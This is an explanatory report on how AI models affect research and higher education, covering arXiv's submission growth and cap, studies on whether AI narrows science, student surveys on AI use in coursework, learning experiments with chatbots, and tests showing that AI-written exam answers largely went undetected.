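If the model was certainly exposed to the draft, its agreement with the draft provides no additional evidence that the result is correct. Even a one-in-five chance of exposure removes more than half of the gain in confidence. A company's statement that exposure is unlikely may therefore be enough to clear it of misconduct, but not to establish its model's output as independent confirmation.

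A laboratory with a growing backlog of untested ideas might easily mistake its own hypothesis for independent advice from a model. Its members might discuss the hypothesis with a model for months, then ask a newer version which idea to test first and take its answer as a second opinion. The newer version could repeat their hypothesis even if it wasn't trained on those discussions, since many chatbots can now draw on a user's earlier conversations or files.

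The Navier–Stokes proof needs no further confirmation, and experiments had confirmed the mechanism that Penadés's team found before the co-scientist was tested, so these disputes cast no doubt on either result. They do affect how much the test shows about the co-scientist. If it can solve a ten-year puzzle from scratch, it should be useful on many others, but if it can only take the last step from a nearly complete published answer, it will help mainly where such answers exist. For the same reason, other biologists would want to know how closely people guided the enzyme search before paying for a similar one.

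### Sharing unpublished ideas with a chatbot

According to Newsroom America, Mestre stopped using Claude after the announcement about ARTs. Mestre was also worried that Anthropic might use the team's information to train future versions. A report in *Science*, summarised in Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), found that the researchers it discussed were still using AI but had become more interested in what happens to their data. These are a few people's reactions, and no survey has yet measured the effect on scientists more widely.

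Neither Mestre nor Buckmaster claims to have proof that a company used their work, but scientists can have reason to be careful about what they type into a chatbot even without proof. Asking a chatbot to tidy a draft may save half an hour, while a scientist whose rival publishes first can lose several years' work, so even a small risk could outweigh the benefit. Students asking standard textbook questions have almost nothing to lose.

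OpenAI says that by default it does not train on what its business customers type, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. But Research POP points out that a promise not to train on conversations may still allow a company to analyse them in other ways. For its study of scientists' use, OpenAI had software sort their messages by topic. Similar analysis could show which problems are attracting attention, or where people seem close to an answer. A few specialists who keep asking about the same unusual enzyme would stand out even if the company had removed their names. *Science* raised this possibility but did not report that any company had done it.

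Scientists who want more control can run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own computers. This takes technical skill, and the best open models are some months behind the leading commercial ones. Those who use a commercial service can keep dated copies of their drafts and conversations elsewhere. The copies can show when an idea first appeared and what information the model had been given by then, though they won't prevent a leak. Scientists who instead delete their conversations from the service would destroy their own evidence, and the company might still keep a copy for some time.

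## More papers, narrower topics and new limits on submission

Few papers written with a model's help lead to a dispute over credit, but the growing number of papers is becoming a problem. The preprint archive arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions grew by an average of about 10 per cent a year until 2024, and have grown by about 40 per cent a year since. The extra papers may add knowledge, or they may spread about the same amount over more papers.

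### Output before and after adoption

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues measured how much more authors write once they use a language model. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024, leaving out core AI research because it was growing quickly anyway. They searched the abstracts for wording typical of GPT-3.5 and counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that scored above a threshold. They then compared adopters' submissions before and after that date with those of similar non-adopters.

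Adopters' output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43 to 89 per cent depending on the archive, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. One would expect this pattern if models mainly save people the effort of writing in a second language.

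Because the team compared authors with their own past, a lifelong habit of writing a lot cannot explain the result, but a change in circumstances could. For example, someone who has just finished three projects has three papers to write and a good reason to try ChatGPT. Authors also have to post a paper to count as adopters, so a productive spell makes them more likely to count. If the detector wrongly flagged a hypothetical 5 per cent of abstracts, an author who posted ten papers would have a 40 per cent chance of counting as an adopter by mistake, compared with 10 per cent for an author who posted two. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity, and they do not claim to have identified a causal effect.

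Total output has also grown faster since 2022, though not everywhere. In the papers that Bekkerman and colleagues studied, annual computer science output from Asia rose by about 1,000 papers a year before 2023 and by about 4,500 a year afterwards. Some of that increase must come from the boom in AI research itself. In mathematics, growth outside Asia was marginal. Models probably help people write more papers, but the exact percentage increase is less certain.

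### When good prose stops being a good sign

Referees and editors have long treated careful writing as a rough sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is. They scored the writing in preprints posted since 2023, counting longer sentences and words as more complex, and checked which preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of language-model use, but less likely if they seemed to involve a model. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

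Good writing would become a weaker sign of a sound paper if language models improved the prose of weak papers most. Suppose half of all submissions are sound, and 80 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the weak ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 73 per cent chance of being sound. If models raise those shares to 95 and 90 per cent, the chance drops to 51 per cent, so an editor learns almost nothing from the prose.

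The reversal needs a further explanation, and the data fit two. More complex prose may mean that a model wrote more of the text, and authors who rely most on a model may have the least to report. Or referees may recognise the style and mark it down, in which case some of the research is better than its scores suggest. Either way, Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose will judge them by the author's reputation and university instead. That would hurt many of the researchers whom models have helped most.

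### Forty years of papers that use AI

The best-known evidence that AI narrows research is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in 2026. The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology, medicine and physics. Software trained on papers from AI journals and conferences used titles and abstracts to classify 310,957 of the papers, or 0.75 per cent, as using AI. Its F1 score against experts' judgements was 0.875.

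The software looks for AI used as a research method, including statistical techniques decades older than ChatGPT. It therefore counts a chemist who has ChatGPT draft every paper as someone who doesn't use AI. The studies by Hao and colleagues and by Kusumegi and colleagues mostly measure different activities, though people often cite both as evidence about "AI in science".

Scientists who used AI published far more and received far more citations than those who did not, and they led their first project 1.37 years sooner. Most of the difference in output seems to come from the kind of scientist who adopts AI:

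| Scientists compared | Papers per year, AI users relative to others | Citations per year, AI users relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.02 times | 4.84 times |
| Those who published every year for at least ten years | 2.41 times | 4.31 times |
| Those with similar early careers, in their tenth year | 1.10 times | 1.24 times |

For the citations in the last row, Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had received similar numbers of citations up to then but never used it. To compare numbers of papers, they matched scientists on early output in the same way. Even these smaller advantages may be overestimates. The more papers a scientist writes, the more likely it is that at least one uses AI, and a single such paper removes the scientist from the comparison group, which leaves too few prolific people in it.

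To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that gives each paper a position in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 papers at random, calculated their average position and found the paper furthest from it:

knowledge extent = largest distance from any paper in the sample to the average position

They did this 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for other papers in each discipline. The typical extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. This measure depends on one extreme paper, so 999 near-identical papers and one outlier would look broad. But AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, based on how evenly papers are spread.

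Hao and colleagues write in their summary that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but their comparison does not establish this. They compared AI papers with other papers, not science as a whole with and without AI. If the 0.75 per cent of papers that use AI concentrate on fewer topics and the other 99.25 per cent cover the same topics as before, the range of science as a whole does not shrink. It would shrink only if scientists who took up AI abandoned topics that nobody else then studied.

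Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cite each other 22 per cent less often when that work used AI. Ten papers that cite the same work form 45 pairs in which one could cite the other, and if nine pairs did so when the work did not use AI, about seven would when it did. Researchers seem to gather around a popular AI result but build less on each other's work. However, the papers that followed any one AI paper covered slightly more ground than usual.

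Very little of this evidence concerns language models. Only 4.8 million of the papers, about 12 per cent, date from 2023 or later, and language models were just one of the AI methods in use by then. Hao and colleagues repeated most of the analysis on these recent papers and got results in the same direction, which they describe as preliminary. They could not repeat the career analysis because too little time had passed.

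### Does AI narrow science, or go where the data are?

Neural networks need data to train on, so some clustering of AI-assisted work in data-rich topics would be almost inevitable even if AI had never changed anyone's mind about what to study. Hao and colleagues found that AI was more common in topics with more data, with a correlation of 0.24 for papers up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since then. A topic's funding and earlier citation record had almost no relationship with how much AI its researchers used.

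This correlation supports the view that researchers in data-rich fields adopt AI, rather than that AI draws researchers into those fields, but it doesn't settle the matter. Hao and colleagues estimated how much data a topic had from how often its papers used words such as "dataset", which papers that use AI are especially likely to contain, so part of the correlation may come from the measure itself. AI papers also remained more concentrated than other papers among topics with similar amounts of data. A better test would follow the same scientists over time to see whether they moved to more crowded topics after adopting AI.

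Language models need a separate test, because a scientist can use one to edit a paper or suggest a question even in a field with no datasets. If they narrow research, it is more likely because they give many people similar suggestions, or encourage the safer questions that scientists reported in Google's survey.

Studies of language models have so far found little narrowing and some broadening. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting a model, authors were 12 per cent more likely to cite books. The works they cited were also about four and a half months newer on average and had slightly fewer citations. These changes are small, and authors who start using a model may also be changing their research in other ways.

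Records of 246 million visits to arXiv provide a check that doesn't depend on detecting AI-written prose. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. People who reached arXiv through Bing then opened books 26 per cent more often, relative to people who came through Google, and chose newer and less cited papers. The chatbot may have attracted a different kind of user to Bing, but this is still better evidence than comparing people who chose to use a model with people who did not. The result seems to conflict with Naser's finding that models suggest papers that are already highly cited, but Naser's models were recalling papers from their training text, while Bing was searching the web.

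Researchers can read more widely without working on a wider range of questions. The main evidence against a narrowing of topics is the finding by Bekkerman and colleagues that diversity hardly changed after 2022 in most fields. But they measured diversity as the average distance between random pairs of papers, on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily miss a modest amount of crowding. Suppose 5 per cent of a field's papers crowd into one topic, and the distance between any two of them falls from 0.97 to 0.80. Only one random pair in 400 would come from that group, so the average would fall by about 0.0004. A change that small would not be noticeable in the health sciences, where the average has been falling by about 0.0007 a year since 2022, which Bekkerman and colleagues attribute to stock phrases they failed to remove.

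Individual papers can also become more original while the literature becomes more uniform. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research that uses AI as a method scores higher on two measures of novelty and receives more citations, although much depends on how researchers adopt it. A hundred papers that each apply machine learning to a different subject for the first time might all count as novel and still have much in common.

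On present evidence, then, language models are more clearly increasing the number of papers than reducing the variety of their subjects.

### Two papers a month

arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators received almost 9,000 requests for help arising from the September 2026 submissions. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and taking up much of the moderators' time. Gault (2026) reports that other authors could wait days or weeks as a result.

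According to Boboris, the time it took to write papers used to limit how many anyone could submit, and moderators had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded that limit. The cap takes the place of that limit while arXiv works out a longer-term policy. It should make authors choose which work is worth submitting and discourage them from dividing one study into several thin papers. But it applies regardless of quality, so a researcher with three good papers in October has to hold one back, while someone with two poor papers can submit both.

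Avasthi (2026) objects that even rejected papers count towards the cap, and that the speed at which science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteers have. Scientists who use AI to get from a question to a result in days will notice this most. The cap applies to whoever submits the paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out, but a scientist who works alone can't. Zhao and colleagues found false references more often in papers by single authors, so limiting these authors more may help moderators, but it also penalises careful people who have no co-authors.

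In October arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 per cent more than in September, but only 1 per cent more per day, because October is a day longer. One month's figures cannot show what would have happened without the cap. If Dietterich is right that the worst offenders are few, the cap was never likely to reduce the total much. The cap also does not limit the total, since about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would match October's record.

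Other limits apply to particular kinds of paper or author. About a year before the cap, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. SocArXiv, a social science archive, rejected most papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025 to reduce its moderators' workload, according to its director, Cohen (2026). Such rules narrow an archive's contents far more directly than any effect of language models found so far, though authors can post the papers elsewhere.

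Since January 2026, new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author. Before then, an academic email address was enough. For 2027, ICLR, the machine-learning conference whose referee scores Kusumegi and colleagues used, lets each author submit up to 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major AI conference. Treating newcomers more strictly has some logic, since they have no record to judge them by. It is also an example of reputation replacing prose as the sign of quality, which Kusumegi and colleagues feared.

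### The paper as evidence of understanding

Limits like these make less sense if the extra papers are good, as many in theoretical computer science may be. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that it is becoming more common for work done almost entirely by AI to be as good as papers at the major conferences.

A correct and important proof is valuable whoever or whatever produced it. But papers have also served as evidence that their authors understand the subject, and universities rely on this evidence when they hire and promote people. It used to be fairly good, because it was hard to write a convincing paper about a problem one did not understand. An author who doesn't understand a proof cannot repair a gap in it, answer questions about it or see where else the method might work. Checking the proof by computer would establish that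 it is correct, but not whether the author understands it.

A conference could try to restore that evidence by limiting each author to five submissions, publishing every submission under its authors' names, and requiring a video in which an author explains the work.

The limit of five would make authors choose which papers to submit, as arXiv's cap does. It could also harm people who had not submitted too much themselves, such as a student whose supervisor had used up the allowance on other projects. Publishing every submission would put authors' reputations at risk before review, which should deter them from submitting work they cannot defend. It would also give them a dated public record if somebody later disputed who had an idea first. However, anyone could compare the submissions with the accepted papers and see whose work the conference had rejected. This could hurt a doctoral student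 looking for a job more than an established professor.

Only the video would test understanding directly. Explaining a proof aloud is harder than putting one's name to it, but an author could read from a script that a model wrote, and only one author would have to appear. Videos might also favour confident speakers of English, at a time when models have made it easier for less confident speakers to write in English. Unscripted questions would be a better test but would take far more of the reviewers' time.

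If a conference received 1,700 submissions, each with a ten-minute video, just watching every video once would take about 280 hours.

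## What students report about AI in assessed work

Universities use coursework much as conferences use papers, as evidence that the author understands the subject. The quality of that evidence now depends on what students have language models do for them. Most of what researchers know about this comes from asking students.

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, asked students about their peers as well as themselves. Between June and September 2026 they surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College (a selective university in New Hampshire), 332 students about to start there, and 1,003 students at four-year colleges across the United States. About a quarter of Dartmouth's undergraduates replied, in return for a $20 gift card. International students made up 26 per cent of those who replied but 13 per cent of the student body. The national sample came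 from a polling company's panel and was weighted to be representative.

### What students say about themselves and their peers

Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, gives the national figures task by task:

| Use of AI | Say they do it | Say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
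| Summarising assigned readings | 39% | 60% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Getting problem-set answers without taking time to understand them | 11% | 49% |
| Pasting in AI text with little editing | 8% | 50% |

The two columns nearly match for explaining concepts, which few people would be ashamed of, and differ most for pasting. The difference in essay drafting was even larger at Dartmouth, where about 17 per cent of undergraduates said they used AI for this and 63 per cent said their peers did (Dartmouth, 2026).

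Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think under-reporting is undoubtedly part of the explanation. Students have good reason to hide misuse, even in a survey. Sehgal and colleagues compared online workers' answers with their ChatGPT histories and found that many more had used AI than admitted it.

But the columns don't measure the same thing. The first gives the share of students who do something, and the second gives the share who say that their peers do it, which isn't an estimate of how many peers do. Suppose 8 per cent of students really do paste in AI text, and each student knows the habits of eight classmates. The chance of knowing at least one who pastes is:

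1 − (1 − 0.08)⁸ ≈ 0.49

So about half of students could truthfully say that they know someone who does it, even if nobody lied about their own behaviour.

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon considered whether students were reporting the worst behaviour they had seen. They could not rule it out, but pointed out that the two columns match well for other uses. This is a fair objection, because by the same calculation nearly every student would know somebody who uses AI to explain concepts, yet only 58 per cent said that their peers did. The explanation could still hold if misuse is more visible, since students notice and talk about a classmate who pastes in a whole essay but may not hear about one who asks a chatbot to explain a concept.

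Students' reports of their peers' use also vary suspiciously little, from 49 to 60 per cent, while reports of their own use range from 8 to 61 per cent. Many students may have answered every question about peers from a general impression that everybody uses AI. In that case, the 50 per cent figure is very weak evidence about pasting in particular.

Students may also define misuse more narrowly for themselves than for their classmates. A student who copies a solution and then reads it may feel that they took time to understand it, but see only the copying when a classmate does the same.

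Other surveys have found similar gaps, though some are less surprising than they look. The Hechinger Report described a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates in which 60 per cent said they used AI tools and 90 per cent believed that the average student did. If 60 per cent of students do use AI, the 90 per cent were right, because the typical student is a user.

In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 20 per cent of the 1,611 respondents said that they usually or always used AI, but 74 per cent believed their peers used it that often. Similarly, 78 per cent said they always or usually followed the rules on AI, but 80 per cent thought their peers followed them only sometimes at best. In its summary, the university considers it equally possible that students under-reported or that they misjudge one another, as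 they do when they overestimate how much their peers drink. The survey reached students through their own instructors, which may have made them less willing to admit to breaking rules.

Teenagers' own use of AI also seems to affect how common they think cheating is. Education Week (2026) reports that six in ten teenagers think students at their school regularly use AI to cheat, rising to three-quarters among those who have used chatbots for their own schoolwork. Users may know more about how their classmates use AI, or they may assume that other students are like them.

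Better-designed surveys could separate these explanations. If students are hiding misuse, a list experiment, in which nobody has to admit to a particular act, should produce a higher figure than a direct question. If they are reporting the worst cases, the figure should be much lower than 50 per cent when they are asked what proportion of their classmates paste in text, or what one particular friend did on the last assignment. If the difference comes from definitions, it should shrink when the questions describe exact actions instead of using phrases such as "little editing". The most convincing check would be to match donated chat histories to the essays students handed in, as Sehgal and colleagues did with online studies.

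Nobody has done this yet. The 8 per cent figure is probably too low, and the 50 per cent figure does not measure how many students paste in AI text.

### What "94 per cent" includes

The best-known British figure is much higher than any of these. In a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, 94 per cent said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*).

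The question listed nine ways of using AI "to prepare assessed work", and students selected any they had ever done. The 94 per cent includes everyone who selected at least one, so a student who had used AI only once, for example to ask what a standard deviation was, would count.

| Ever done to prepare assessed work | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Had AI explain concepts | 61% |
| Had AI summarise an article | 49% |
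| Had AI suggest research ideas | 40% |
| Used AI to structure their thoughts | 39% |
| Used AI to search the internet | 36% |
| Generated text, then edited it before using it | 25% |
| Generated text, then edited it with a digital tool | 17% |
| Generated images, audio or other media | 13% |
| Included AI text directly | 12% |

Students could choose several answers, so the three rows about generated text may overlap. Between 25 and 54 per cent of students must have chosen at least one of them, which is far below 94 per cent.

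The 12 per cent of students who included AI text directly matter most for judging whether a grade reflects the student's own work. That share was 3 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025, so it has quadrupled in two years. But not all of the 12 per cent were cheating, since some assignments now require AI and 15 per cent of students consider this use acceptable.

Small changes in wording can make a large difference to the reported figures. In the summary of the previous HEPI survey, Freeman (2025) wrote that 18 per cent of students had included AI-generated text directly in their work. Stephenson and Armstrong give 8 per cent for text included directly that year, and 18 per cent for text that students had edited with a digital tool.

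Gallup, a polling company, and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 American students from an opt-in online panel in October 2025. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that 57 per cent used AI in their coursework at least weekly. It also reports that 64 per cent use it daily or weekly for help with coursework they don't understand, and 36 per cent for writing papers. The 64 per cent cannot be a share of all students, since only 57 per cent use AI that often for any coursework. Both figures are probably shares of AI users, in which case between 21 and 36 per cent of all students regularly use AI to write papers. That is compatible with the 23 per cent who told Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon that they draft essays with it.

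Students use AI less where their college bans it, but some still use it. Axios (2026) reports that 27 per cent of students who said their college prohibited AI in coursework used it at least weekly, compared with 48 per cent where the college only discouraged it. So a fair number of students will admit to forbidden use, at least when asked how often they use AI rather than whether they misuse it.

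### Unfair take-home work

Students' belief that AI misuse is widespread has consequences even if they overestimate how common it is. In both the Dartmouth and national samples, 70 per cent of students said AI had made take-home work unfair. About 40 per cent of each sample felt they had to use AI because their peers did, compared with 14 per cent of students who had not yet arrived at Dartmouth.

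Those complaints can be justified even if misuse is uncommon. If 8 per cent of a class of 50 hand in pasted work, that is four students. If the teacher gives a fixed number of top grades, those four may take some that others had earned.

Dartmouth suggests that telling students what their peers report might relieve the pressure. This could work if students are misjudging one another, as it might with drinking. But if they under-report their own misuse, the college would be spreading a figure that is too low, and students who have seen cheating might not believe it.

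Research by the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, and Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, found the same mixture of suspicion and pressure. McVitty (2026) reports in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* that more than 300 people from at least 127 institutions took part, including 91 students or student representatives. Students were anxious about declaring their own use of AI and suspected that their peers were gaining illicit benefits from it. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), who work for the two organisations, report in *Making AI work for students* that some students felt pressured to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn. They wanted to save time, or saw AI as the most reliable route to a good grade. Discussions like these cannot show how common such feelings are, but they give reasons that a list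 of tasks would miss.

Students also worry about their own skills. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon write that 92 per cent of Dartmouth undergraduates agree that AI is harmful to writing, the highest agreement on any question in the survey. According to Dartmouth's summary, the statement was that AI *can* hurt the development of writing skills, and 84 per cent of the national sample agreed. Students could agree with that even if they thought AI harmed only lazy students or those who use it for every essay. The answers show that students recognise a risk, but not that 92 per cent write worse than they would have without AI.

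Students' views on whether AI helps them learn depend heavily on their subject. At Dartmouth, 70 per cent of science students said that AI deepens understanding, compared with 48 per cent in the arts and humanities. Differences between fields were twice as large as those between class years. This may be because science students mostly ask AI to explain methods that they must then apply, while humanities students do much of their learning by writing the essay.

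### When students expect to explain their work

For *Trained to stop learning* (2026), the British higher education publication Wonkhe surveyed 1,055 students from 52 British institutions and held focus groups with student representatives. Of the students surveyed, 47 per cent worried that their grades did not fully reflect what they knew, and 38 per cent said they sometimes submitted work they could not fully explain without going back to their sources.

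The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because many academics would also need their notes to explain a paper they wrote last year. Wonkhe also found that students' AI use was far from the top predictor of this gap between submitting work and understanding it, and that features of the assessment predicted the gap better. The gap also existed before AI. One student recalled classmates who wrote about theories in a way that matched the marking criteria but could not say what the theories meant.

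Expecting to have to show their understanding later seemed to change how students used AI. Dickinson and Marshall (2026), in *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning*, describe two students from the same university. A maths student used AI on assignments but did not let it "carry" the work, because an exam on similar material was a few months away. A computing student, whose module had only coursework, said they had no such concern and had used AI to structure a whole assignment on "autopilot". Other students who expected to explain their work in person described using AI to test themselves and check their reasoning.

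This account of how people respond to incentives is believable, but there is little evidence for it. The two students differed in subject as well as in assessment, and the computing student considered the module a weak area. The survey can show only that certain kinds of assessment are correlated with certain habits. Courses with oral exams may also have smaller classes or keener students. A fairer test would be to take one module, tell a random half of the students that they will have to discuss their coursework with a tutor for ten minutes, and compare how the two halves use AI and what they remember.

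### Taking the chatbot away

Students may misjudge their own learning, so surveys cannot show whether AI helps them learn. Experiments can show this by giving some students a chatbot and then testing everyone without one.

The best-known experiment of this kind found that a chatbot harmed learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. After a teacher reviewed the topic, pupils solved practice problems and then sat an exam on the same material without help. During practice, some classes used only their books and notes, others used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group used a tutoring version that gave hints written by teachers and avoided giving away the answer.

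| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | about the same |

Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the plain chatbot as a crutch, and those pupils did not realise they had learned less. The tutoring version avoided this harm, but its large advantage during practice did not lead to better exam results.

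GPT-4, now an old model, got only about half of these practice problems right. Current models would make very few mistakes in high-school maths. This could change the result in either direction, because pupils would see fewer wrong methods but would also have less reason to check an answer before copying it.

A more recent trial found that an ordinary chatbot improved learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on their topic. They randomly assigned students to a computer lab where AI was allowed or one where it was forbidden. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

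Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.3 percentage points (0.25 standard deviations) higher on the first test, or about a third of a question out of five. Only 69 per cent of them used it, so if the whole benefit went to those who did, they gained about 0.36 standard deviations on average. A week later, the advantage for everyone allowed to use AI was 0.27 standard deviations.

The students' behaviour may explain why the result differs from the Turkish one. In the group with access, 44 per cent used AI to explain concepts and only 16 per cent to draft text. They spent 10 per cent less time drafting than the other group and more time reading and searching for information. Everyone in the trial also knew that a test was coming, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Wonkhe's students described this sort of accountability, but the trial can't be used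 to measure its effect because everyone had it. The material also differed, and students may be able to learn some facts about carbon capture from an explanation alone, whereas they need practice to learn to solve equations.

The first test result is less certain because students who had been allowed to use AI broke the rules more often during the test. Some of their advantage may have come from looking up answers. Contractor and Reyes also warn that AI could still reduce learning overall if students use it to avoid effort in their other work. Their trial used GPT-4o, which is more than two years old.

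Other experiments suggest that students do better with AI when they also have help from a person, or when the chatbot is designed for teaching. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Those who had both AI support and feedback from lecturers did best, while those who had only AI scored lowest and were the most confident. Eleftheriou and colleagues found that students learned more from guided hints than from a standard chatbot.

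In the Middlebury trial, students who had been allowed to use AI did better on the tests, and independent graders also gave their essays higher marks. In Turkey, pupils with the plain chatbot scored higher in practice than those without it but learned less, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have misjudged which group had learned more.

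## AI-written exam answers and the validity of unsupervised assessment

In the summer of 2023, psychologists at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written answers to their own department's exams to see whether the markers would notice. The university had moved these exams online, and students took them at home without supervision.

### Thirty-three invented students

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) describe a test for which the university set up accounts for 33 fictitious students. The team used these accounts to submit GPT-4's answers to exams in five modules, covering every year of the degree. Real students were allowed to consult books and the internet but not to use AI. They had two and a half hours to write four short answers, or eight hours for a 1,500-word essay.

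The team gave GPT-4 each question with a one-line instruction and submitted its answers, changing them only to remove reference lists and add simple formatting to the essays. They did not discard weak answers. The markers worked anonymously and did not know about the test, but almost all knew that students might use AI. The department had also told them to look for warning signs, such as answers that seemed too good to be true.

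| Module | Exam | Real scripts | AI scripts | AI scripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 |
| First year, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 |
| Second year, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 |
| Second year, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 |
| Final year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,134 | 63 | 4 |

Markers missed 94 per cent of the AI scripts, even though a flag for any kind of suspected misconduct counted as detection. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI. Because there were so few scripts, the true detection rate could be from about 2 to 15 per cent, but even 15 per cent is low.

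The AI scripts that escaped detection scored on average a little over five marks out of 100 higher than real ones. Only 16 per cent of real scripts scored higher than the typical AI script in the same module. In four modules, the AI scripts almost always had a higher median than a random sample of the same number of real scripts, but in the final-year module this happened only 19 per cent of the time. GPT-4 may have done worse on more abstract questions, but three essays are far too few to tell.

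Scarfe and colleagues acknowledge that some of the real students had probably used AI too, so the grades don't cleanly compare people with a model. The detection rate could also be different now. Markers have seen much more AI writing since 2023, which should help them spot it, but a student trying to cheat would probably edit the text, which the team did not do.

### Other courses and newer models

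A larger study from the same period, *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 on science and engineering. The researchers collected 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, and asked the model each one in eight different ways. The most common of the eight answers was right for 65.8 per cent of questions, which is roughly the score a student who knows nothing about the subject would get by relying entirely on the model.

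At least one of the eight answers was right for 85.1 per cent of questions. To score this well, a student would need to recognise the right answer whenever it appeared among the eight. Also, 62 per cent of the questions were multiple choice, and eight random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The lower figure is therefore more informative.

On average across nine degree programmes, GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent in 91.7 per cent of courses, but at least 70 per cent in only 37 per cent. These figures exclude laboratory work, projects and any question with a diagram, so they do not show that GPT-4 could have earned a degree. Both GPT-4 and students did worse on harder questions. Borges and colleagues call harder questions a "half-solution" because they would also lower the marks of students who do not use AI.

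In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025) tested the version of ChatGPT available in March 2025 on eight first-year exams at University College London. They copied its answers by hand into 40 scripts, and markers graded these alongside the students' scripts. ChatGPT averaged 71.1, a low first-class mark, and the students averaged 69.1, but the difference could be due to chance. The students had taken the exams under supervision, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one at Reading.

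ChatGPT's average mark ranged from 53.8 in integration to 86.2 in multivariable calculus. It lost marks in integration mainly because it relied on results that students don't learn until their third year. A student could probably have prevented this by giving it the lecture notes. Walker and colleagues disguised the scripts and did not test whether markers could spot them.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), markers gave AI-written essays an average of 66.4 and students' essays 66.2. AI-written code did much worse than students' code, scoring 40.7 marks out of 70 compared with 64.3. But models are getting better at hard questions. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested models released between May 2024 and February 2026 on university assignments. Even the older models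 got nearly all the easy game theory questions right, and the newer ones did clearly better on the medium and hard questions.

### A take-home exam that predicted nothing

These studies show what a model could do for a student, and a class at Brown University in 2026 gives a rare view of what students do with one. The economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students a take-home midterm to complete without notes. The average was 96, whereas averages on earlier midterms had been between 65 and 80. Serrano then announced that the final would be supervised, and 27 students dropped the course or missed the exam.

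Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, analysed the scores of the 59 students who remained. (This is Chad Topaz, not the Maxim Topaz of the *Lancet* audit.) The average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final. A harder exam or more anxiety could explain a lower average, but the students who did best on the midterm should still have tended to do best on the final. The correlation between students' two scores was only 0.06, compared with 0.59 between unsupervised and supervised scores in a study of about 2,000 students from before modern chatbots.

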